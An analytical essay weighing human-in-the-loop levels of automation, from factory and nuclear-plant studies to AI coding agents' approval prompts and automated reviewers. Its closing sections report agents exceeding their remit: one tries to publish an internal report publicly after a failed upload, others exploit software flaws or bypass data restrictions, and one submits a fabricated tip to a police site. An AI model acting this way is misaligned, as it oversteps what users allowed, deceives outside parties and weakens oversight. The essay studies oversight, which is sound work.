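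The results for awareness do not fit the theory well. Students understood the state of the game better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made at least part of the choice, than when they played by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter workload, which left more time to look at the screen. That is plausible in a laboratory, where there is nothing else to look at, but the factory's engineer would spend the extra time inspecting the boilers.

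If any level did well both before and after a failure, it was level 2, an intermediate level only one step above manual control. The experiment therefore gives little support for having the machine propose half the ideas or make half the decisions. The study was also small for a comparison of ten levels, and the failures lasted only a minute.

The finding about queues may matter more than the search for a best level. A pilot who programs a route into a flight computer also queues actions for a machine to carry out later. Before the crash near Cali, the crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R", its label on their chart. In the computer's database, R was a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. According to Endsley, the crew took over a minute to notice and then spent several minutes working out what had happened. Choosing the route themselves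 did not keep them aware of where the aircraft was going.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) raises the same concern about AI systems that accept a broad goal and work out the steps. These systems save effort but also queue more tasks, so their supervisors may be less aware and less likely to notice when to intervene.

### The drone experiment

Rebensky and colleagues' experiment with four simulated drones provides more recent evidence. They cite an earlier drone study in which performance improved most when the agent asked for consent, and they reach a similar conclusion.

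Their analysis covers 41 people, who each flew one five-minute mission under each of the four conditions, in varying order. Besides dealing with the labels, participants looked for targets the drones had missed and, at the end, picked a route without enemies for a convoy. The drones were about 92 percent reliable at both spotting and classifying targets. They missed two targets in each mission. They also mislabelled two others, except in the manual condition, where they classified nothing.

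| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress, as participants rated it | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 9.8% | 0% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Rated effectiveness of the team, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

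Accuracy, workload and stress were significantly better under consent and veto than under manual and advice. Advice was not significantly better than manual on any of the three. One participant complained that they still had to categorise each target, which took time even with the agent's opinion on the screen.

The participants improved accuracy less than one might infer from these figures. If the score covers all 26 targets in a mission, drones labelling their own pictures without human correction would have got 22 right, or about 85 percent. Participants with advice did no better, and those under consent or veto corrected, on balance, about one of the drones' four errors.

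Rebensky and colleagues call consent the "sweet spot" between involvement and performance, but the accuracy scores don't support preferring it to veto. The two conditions did not differ significantly, and the gap of about half a percentage point is roughly one extra target every seven missions. Workload was slightly lower under veto, but not significantly.

Their case therefore depends on how well participants caught errors. Under veto, participants left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the missed targets than in any other condition, including manual. This fits the argument for involvement, because participants had to open each item before confirming it under consent but could leave it alone under veto.

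But Rebensky and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, and each mission had only two errors of each kind to catch. The share of wrong labels left uncorrected also rose with each level of autonomy, so advice did better than consent on these errors. Yet in their discussion they credit consent with the best error correction.

The evidence from the choice of route is even weaker. One person chose a wrong route under consent and two did under veto. The largest gap is between manual, with four wrong choices, and advice, with none. Even if these two conditions were equally good, all four errors would fall in the same condition one time in eight. The effectiveness ratings are also inconclusive, because consent scored significantly higher than advice but not than manual or veto.

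Participants left more errors uncorrected under veto, but their rated trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .26). The number of pictures they took by hand, which the study used to measure distrust, did differ significantly (p = .039) and was highest under advice. A joint test of pictures and rated trust was not quite significant (p = .06).

But participants also took pictures to record targets that the drones had missed, so those who took many may have been supervising the drones in the way that supporters of an intermediate level want. The wording of the messages may also have had an effect. Under advice, the messages read that a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy, and under consent, that the drone had "marked" it as one. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the first wording may have led participants to doubt the drones.

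Five minutes also gave participants little time to get bored or to start approving everything out of habit, which is a common worry about AI agents that ask for permission. The drones never stopped working, so nobody had to take over from them. The experiment shows that people did better when the agent filled in the label, and it suggests that they may catch more mistakes if they have to confirm each label. It doesn't show that consent is better than veto overall.

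This defence of consent is also in tension with the original theory. Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a way of being out of the loop. They say that people in this role often perform poorly when they have to intervene, because they have only been following the computer's decisions. By that standard, an engineer who approves repairs all night is not sharing the work in a way that keeps them in the loop.

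### Whether any level is best in general

Onnasch and colleagues doubt any simple rule that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation can bring benefits, but it also seems to add some risk that the human will take over badly.

They are right that an intermediate level of autonomy has drawbacks, but it could still be the best compromise. Suppose the advice and autonomous versions of the cooling agent lose the factory as much production time as before, and the consent version loses an amount between the two.

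| Version | Minutes lost when the agent works | Minutes lost when it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 20 | 60 |
| Consent | 14 | 80 |
| Alone | 12 | 180 |

Each increase in autonomy saves time on ordinary faults but loses time after a breakdown, as Onnasch and colleagues expect. Requiring the engineer's consent loses the least time on average if the agent breaks down on between about 2 and 23 percent of faults. Below that range, the factory loses the least time by letting the agent act alone, and above it, by having the agent only give advice.

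Now suppose that consent takes 16 minutes on an ordinary fault and 120 after a breakdown, halfway between the times for the other two versions. Consent is then never the single best choice, because one of the other two versions always does at least as well.

An intermediate level of autonomy works best when the first steps of automation bring most of the benefit and the last steps bring most of the harm. The meta-analysis can't show whether this is usually true, because its ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. Neither side has shown that its preferred pattern holds in general, and which pattern holds probably varies with the task and how often the machine fails.

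Endsley's later work is also less optimistic about intermediate levels. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) applies her "automation conundrum" to AI. She counts a machine as more automated not only if its level is higher, but also if it handles more functions, runs for longer or completes longer sequences of steps. An agent that asks for consent once and then carries out a forty-step repair is nominally at an intermediate level, but it may leave the engineer with little idea of what is happening.

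The engineer may not realise she has lost track. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. A designer therefore can't rely on her to check more carefully when her awareness drops. The National Academies conclude that people are more aware at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop.

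Teams can also vary the level of autonomy over time instead of looking for the best fixed level. The engineer could run the cooling system by hand for an hour each night and leave it to the agent for the rest of the night. According to the National Academies, periods of manual work can improve engagement and help people retain their skills. Their report also describes a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload.

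Either the person or the machine has to decide when to change the level of autonomy. In the limited research so far, letting the person decide has generally worked better, with benefits for workload and performance, and people have generally preferred it. But people may be too busy to change the level when they most need to, and a machine that changes it by itself can surprise them.

The intermediate view is defensible only in a narrower form, without the claim that one level is best for every task. Where a failure would be especially harmful, people should keep a role in choosing what to do. Onnasch and colleagues accept this and add that people should keep a role in carrying it out too. The evidence for a role in carrying out actions is somewhat better, since the students in the box game recovered faster when they had been helping with the actions, while who chose the actions made little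 difference to performance. The case for a role in choosing depends more on the argument that people can't choose well without knowing the state of the process. In the factory, the engineer might choose and start every repair that affects the furnace and leave the rest to the agent.

An intermediate level of autonomy isn't possible when a person would be too slow. The National Academies mention cybersecurity, where an AI system may have to act before anyone can respond. They recommend putting particular effort into making such a system's behaviour visible.

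*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers still most often assume a medium level of autonomy is beneficial, although they are uncertain where the optimum lies. In a large survey of German workers, however, Niehaus and colleagues found that a substantial part of automation happens at the decision-making stage, with people carrying out what the machine has decided. This arrangement is also intermediate if one only counts how much of the task the machine does, but it takes away the choice that supporters of an intermediate level most want people to keep.

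## The view that levels of autonomy predict little in expert work

The lumberjack effect and the case for an intermediate level both depend on the assumption that designers can predict something about the people who work with a machine from how autonomous it is. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt this for complex workplaces. After twenty years of experiments with realistic simulators, they report that models based on levels of autonomy have been little help in predicting how well people perform.

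Jamieson and Skraaning made their case in a reply to Kaber, who had run the box-game experiment with Endsley. Kaber agreed that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he thought more detailed models would predict better, and he wanted designers to keep using the existing ones until something could replace them. They replied that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a model with poor predictions useful. After 65 years of research, they suspected that the concept itself was faulty. They also doubted that researchers would ever have enough data to predict performance in each new system.

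### Few experiments with professionals

Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included non-students, and not all of those participants were experts at the task. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) gave military personnel a drone-routing task outside their expertise. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) tested active-duty personnel on an imagined future task that only partly matched their knowledge. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots.

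In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed these experiments alongside two of their own. The values are Kendall's tau, computed as in the meta-analysis. A dash means the table has no value.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual control | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | Military personnel | −.82 | – | – | 0 |
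| Cummings and Mitchell | Military personnel | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| First procedure experiment | Nuclear plant staff | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second procedure experiment | Nuclear plant operators | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

The results show no consistent pattern, and Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that little evidence supports a predictive model of complex work. They accept that levels of autonomy may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and they point out that the meta-analysis would probably look stronger if it excluded the professionals.

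But the table has little data on failures, since only two of the six experiments have a value for the return to manual control. The zeros are also weak evidence, because the ranking method ignores differences that are not statistically significant, and small experiments rarely produce significant ones. Endsley has pointed out that Calhoun and colleagues had six participants and that Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level. People in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did worse at the highest level (p = .07), but the table lists this as 0. Metzger and Parasuraman's 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14), which the table also lists as 0. So nobody had clearly shown the effect in professionals, but these experiments could easily have missed it.

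The first procedure experiment, run in 2002 at a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, seems to show a benefit of automation without the drawbacks. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, the participants were mostly engineers, although a table in the slides lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures. The reported statistics would fit an experiment with only six people, each working with three versions of the system.

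Professionals may also respond to different features of a machine than students do. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of rail signallers and the automation they used at work, only partly reproduced laboratory findings about trust. The main difference between signallers who often intervened and those who rarely did was how well they understood the automation, not how reliable or competent they considered it.

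### Systems that form no ladder

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that real systems often have no single level of autonomy. An airliner has an autopilot that steers, an autothrottle that controls engine power, a flight director that shows the pilot where to steer, and a computer that manages the route. Pilots can switch these on separately. One pilot might steer by hand while the autothrottle holds the speed, and another might let the autopilot steer and set the power by hand. Neither arrangement is clearly more automated.

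In 2013, a working group reported to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that several airlines had started with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy and prescribed how to use them. After training and flying with these policies, the airlines concluded that the scheme "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They then allowed pilots to choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

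ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, later repeated the working group's concern that policies focused on using automation, or particular levels of it, instead of treating it as a tool for managing the flight path. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends guidance on combinations of manual and automated control. It warns that a policy that covers only automation can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the machine.

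Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar reaction. When Clinton Chapman of the drilling company Schlumberger went through two of the best-known scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, at a 2014 workshop and asked whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody did. This is only an anecdote, and a scale can be useless to engineers even if autonomy does affect operators, but it counts against Kaber's claim that the scales are useful.

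Jamieson and Skraaning found it just as hard to assign levels in a nuclear plant. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six simulator scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these judgements against records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how much work the operators had done by hand. Different ways of combining these measures gave different answers, so the two researchers could justify almost any classification.

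The factory's cooling system could cause the same trouble. If a thermostat runs all night and an automatic program closes six valves in ten seconds, the thermostat does more than the program when one counts hours but less when one counts actions.

This is a good argument against assigning a single level of autonomy to a whole plant or aircraft, but a weaker one against comparing two versions of the same machine. If one version of the cooling agent waits for approval before a repair and the other doesn't, with everything else unchanged, the second is clearly more autonomous. Only an experiment can show whether that difference matters to an experienced engineer.

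### The nuclear plant study

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports such an experiment, the second procedure experiment in the table. The data came from 2002, and the original researchers had not designed the experiment to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out test procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each crew used all four versions of a computer system that helped with the procedures, one manual and three increasingly automated.

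Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the larger relief valves closed as they should. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The next step required that valve to be closed, so the automation could not continue. The crew was supposed to notice the problem and shut off the flow with a separate block valve.

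A second fault, such as a leak or a failed pump, then made the stuck valve more dangerous by bringing the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve again. The four scenarios had different faulty valves and second faults, and the researchers assigned them at random to the four degrees of automation.

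Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant difference in response time, task performance or workload between four degrees of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. This upward trend was significant (p = .01), but the overall test for differences in situation awareness between the four degrees was borderline (p = .05).

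### The objections of Wickens and colleagues

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with professionals but made five objections to it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and defended the study again in 2024.

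One objection is that the fault was in a valve, while the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues wanted the aid itself to become unavailable or give wrong instructions. A more automated aid that keeps working might even help a crew deal with a broken valve, so its users would have no reason to do worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the valve also stopped the automation. Endsley, who accepts the other four objections, agrees with them on this one because many real automation failures are like this. So the objection is only partly right. The study tested a failure in which the automation stops and leaves people with a problem it can't solve, but not one in which it gives wrong information, as when the cooling agent reports that it has closed a valve that is still open.

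Wickens and colleagues have a stronger argument about situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important several process parameters had been, and the researchers compared the operators' ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out things they didn't know when they needed to.

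In their defence, Jamieson and Skraaning say that no measure of awareness has been validated enough in process control, and that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind. They developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for a method that tracked where operators looked. Scores from that method had correlated with an established awareness test in two studies, with a magnitude of about .5, but this is evidence for the eye-tracking method and not for the questionnaire.

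They also find the criticism disingenuous because the 2014 meta-analysis itself used indirect measures of awareness. They are right about the meta-analysis, but this doesn't improve their own measure. Wickens and colleagues also suspected that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. That is less of a problem, since the same crews used every version, and their general knowledge can't easily explain why scores rose with automation. Most plausibly, the more automated versions helped operators see which parameters were relevant, but it is unknown whether operators knew the current values better.

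The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more trouble from being out of the loop, and these effects were clearly significant. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these results too easily. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model predicts performance, not opinions, and that the operators may have disliked the automation or found it unfamiliar.

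This objection has some weight because experienced operators may notice difficulties that a few measurements miss. But people are poor judges of their own awareness, so the ratings can't show that the crews would have handled a failure worse. The ratings are still a reason to look for harm that response times didn't reveal.

Wickens and colleagues also argued that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the performance tests may have had low statistical power. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant difference (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance). They estimated the power of this analysis at .94.

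That answer makes a large effect on these measures less likely. But a power of .94 means a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size, so the study could still have missed a smaller one. A range of plausible effects would be more useful to a designer. If crews with the most automated version were between ten seconds faster and ten seconds slower, the designer could probably ignore the difference. If the range extended to five minutes slower, the result would offer little reassurance, even with the same p-value.

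The remaining objection is that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it can't test both sides of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the study inconsistently. Their earlier table gives it a value for routine performance and none for the return to manual control, but the 2020 article treats its performance results as responses to a failure. They could point to the French experiment, which measured both kinds of performance, but it has the weaknesses already described.

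The objection is correct, but it doesn't save the prediction about failures, because researchers can test that without routine data. It matters mainly because nobody knows how much the automation changed the crews' work. If the most automated version saved them little effort, they had little chance to come to depend on it, and losing it wouldn't have hurt them much.

### What counts as an automation failure

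The dispute about the valve led to a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers little more than the kind of failure used in most experiments, in which a machine suddenly stops for no apparent reason. Broad definitions, such as Wickens's, include anything a machine does that its users don't expect.

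They proposed three main kinds of automation failure. An elementary failure affects one automatic function, as when it loses power or has a programming error. A systemic failure involves other parts of the system, for example when a faulty sensor misleads automation that is otherwise working properly, as on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. In an interaction breakdown, the design doesn't suit its users, perhaps because the machine can enter a mode they can't see. Separately, they listed human and organisational mistakes, such as switching automation off by accident.

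Endsley criticised this scheme for mixing causes with effects and for blaming operators for design problems. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had wanted to help researchers build realistic experiments, not to explain accidents, and that their list attributed most human mistakes to causes such as poor training and excessive workload. They agreed that evidence about people's responses was missing and said they were running experiments on systemic failures. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to broaden the idea further to include failures in systems of several people and several machines.

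The distinction is useful even without a complete theory behind it. If the cooling agent loses power, the engineer knows at once that she has to take over. If a faulty pressure sensor gives it wrong readings, the agent keeps working and its reports look normal, so she first has to notice that something is wrong. A result about one kind of failure may not apply to the other.

Endsley's strongest criticism of the plant study is that after the first stuck valve, crews would probably have expected another, so later faults would not have surprised them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that crews still varied widely in whether they thought of the block valve and how quickly they used it. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but it doesn't show that the faults were surprising, because a crew can expect a fault and still not know how to fix it. The first phase of each scenario also gave crews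 a chance to observe the fault before it became dangerous.

The study had eight crews and four degrees of automation, so only about two crews could have faced their first stuck valve at each degree. It therefore provides very little evidence about first failures, which Wickens expects to do the most harm.

Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks and that clear displays might have protected them. Jamieson and Skraaning reject the first suggestion, since the crews had to monitor the plant and deal with several problems at once. On the second, they argue that the lumberjack model predicts harm from automation in general, so its supporters can't defend it by naming conditions under which the harm disappears. Endsley says the model predicts only that problems become more likely. This is reasonable, but a designer then needs to know in advance which conditions matter, and the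 model's supporters have not shown which ones do in expert work.

Endsley cites accidents as evidence that experts are vulnerable too. She reviewed a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation and judged that 58 percent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. This shows that professionals can lose track of what a machine is doing, but it can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out the flights on which pilots used the same automation safely.

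In observations of ordinary flights, the FAA working group also found that airline pilots sometimes skipped cross-checks, which it attributed to competing demands and to systems so reliable that checking seemed to bring little benefit. Skipped checks rarely affected the flight path. Expertise evidently doesn't stop people from checking less, but a very reliable adviser could have the same effect as a very reliable autopilot.

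### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare at least two versions of one machine that differ only in autonomy, with operators who have had enough practice to rely on it. Researchers would first measure routine performance to confirm that the more autonomous version took over some of the work. The machine would then fail without warning while the operators were busy with other tasks. It should stop for some operators and give wrong information to others. Researchers should measure both what the operators know about the state of the plant when the failure happens and how well they recover.

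Such a test would need many experts. A crew can be surprised by a first failure only once, so each crew would provide one useful result. By standard calculations, detecting even a large difference between two versions (0.8 standard deviations) with 80 percent power takes about 26 crews per version. With crews of three, one kind of failure would require 156 licensed operators. A medium difference (0.5 standard deviations) would require 384. Laboratories could pool their results or give each crew several failures, but repeated failures would mostly show how people cope once they expect trouble.

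## The view that people should hand over more step-by-step control

Few laboratories could recruit hundreds of licensed operators for a study. AI agents already have far more users than that, and the companies that run them can count every request for approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used such records to argue against requiring people to approve an agent's actions one at a time.

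Suppose the consent version of the cooling agent makes 200 requests a night, and the engineer can spare an hour for them. That gives her 18 seconds per request, too little time to go and look at a valve. Nearly all the requests are sound, so approving without looking usually turns out fine, and within a week she approves them as they appear. Her review still takes an hour and delays the agent, but it gives the factory little protection. If the agent instead presented five plans a night, each covering many small actions, she could spend 12 minutes on each. She might then ask whether the furnace needs full cooling tonight, which she would be unlikely to consider when reviewing a request about a single valve.

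Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Supporters of delegation still want people to supervise by settling the goal and the plan, then stepping in if the work goes wrong.

### How people use a coding agent

Most of the data come from Claude Code, an agent that writes, changes and runs software. At the time of the first study, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

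Interruptions also rose with experience. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic infers that people start by checking each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, and later let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

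The default setting explains part of the rise in auto-approval. Everyone started with approvals switched on, so even people who never wanted them had to change the setting first. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the agent after a week are counted only among the new users. Anthropic suggests that users steadily came to trust the agent more, but the data only record their behaviour.

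The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, while someone using auto-approval has to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could become more common without anyone watching more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help. The most useful figure would be the share of the agent's mistakes that users stopped in time, but usage records don't contain it.

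There is better evidence that people already concentrate on plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

Users who knew more about the task also got more work out of each instruction. A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated intermediate or above ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. People who hand over longer stretches of work also tend to get better results, but that may be because they know what to ask for, and a novice who only delegated more might do no better.

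The agent can also involve a person by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions outnumbered the users' interruptions. Such questions help a supervisor who isn't watching, provided the agent recognises when it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

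### Manual review against automatic approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) directly compares human approval with auto mode, in which an automated check decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead. It reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex and look harder at plans.

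An approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review requests. Suppose the cooling agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. An engineer who examines them all and rejects only the bad ones approves 97 percent, but so does one who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one bad request. If only five requests are bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent. The figure for plans has the same weakness, since people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

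Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones.

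| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because every command in the table was dangerous. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The results don't show that fatigue was the main reason for the misses. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Testers were also already missing about 83 percent near the start. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their ordinary work, while others may not have recognised the danger or cared about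 code that wasn't theirs. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help testers recognise danger or make them care about the code.

Developers working on their own projects have more to lose, so they might catch more than the testers did. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, so a complete comparison needs false-alarm rates for both people and auto mode. Anthropic earlier found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but it gives no matching figure for the testers.

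Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall risk of using either mode. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.72 with auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have kept manual approval for that reason. The experiment with testers avoids this selection problem because auto mode and the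 testers judged the same commands.

In auto mode, an automated reviewer handles most approvals in place of the person. The experiment therefore supports using a better reviewer, but not letting an agent act without review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated reviewer missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping approvals, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully.

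Many users already hand over some step-by-step control. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. If a designer requires approval for every action, users may switch the approvals off and have no other safeguard in their place.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, and in this case Anthropic raised it by changing a default. Future usage figures will be even weaker evidence of what users want, because many people keep the default setting.

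Anthropic also sells the product. An agent that stops less often can do more work, and the company promotes auto mode partly by saying that its users complete more. Anthropic did publish the 17 percent figure, which counts in its favour, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the experiment with testers, using commands that Anthropic did not choose.

Another weakness of having people review plans instead of individual actions is that some dangerous steps arise only when a plan goes wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A person who had read the plan beforehand would have seen only an ordinary upload.

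### The case for keeping people in the decision

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that handing more control to an agent increases the risk to people. They rank systems by how far an AI model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths set by programmers, picks tools, or decides whether to take another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this beyond constraints set in advance.

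They draw the line there because developers still control which code an agent can use at the lower levels. A developer can, for example, stop such an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around a barrier or cause harm that nobody had built a barrier against. Steps that look safe one at a time can also cause harm together, and an early error can affect everything that follows. If the cooling agent misreads one sensor, it will base every later repair on that reading unless someone intervenes. A person who approves each repair has several chances to notice that the repairs make no sense together.

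Mitchell and colleagues argue that trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to trust a system when it errs if it is usually right. They accept that autonomy can have benefits, such as saving time, but find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Some supporters of artificial general intelligence hope that it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system too.

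Their evidence consists of research, product descriptions and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but they did not compare how often agents caused harm at different levels of autonomy. Their evidence therefore doesn't show how much the risk rises, or how much of it a given approval step removes.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against each other. The false alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but those people faced one momentous decision and had other evidence to check it against. Someone approving their two-hundredth file change of the day often has neither a single important decision to focus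 on nor other evidence to consult.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Claude Code would rank at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even if its user approved every command, because it would still write and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it may do, and a supporter of delegation can accept both. The two sides mainly disagree about whether someone who is no longer asked about each action will find out about an action in time to reject it.

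### Errors that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gave examples of agents that acted on real websites in unintended ways. Some exploited software flaws or worked around data restrictions, and others submitted forms they should not have. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

In one automated test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer.

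According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than two months later. They called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. A spam filter had caught it, which prevented further harm before anyone knew there was a problem.

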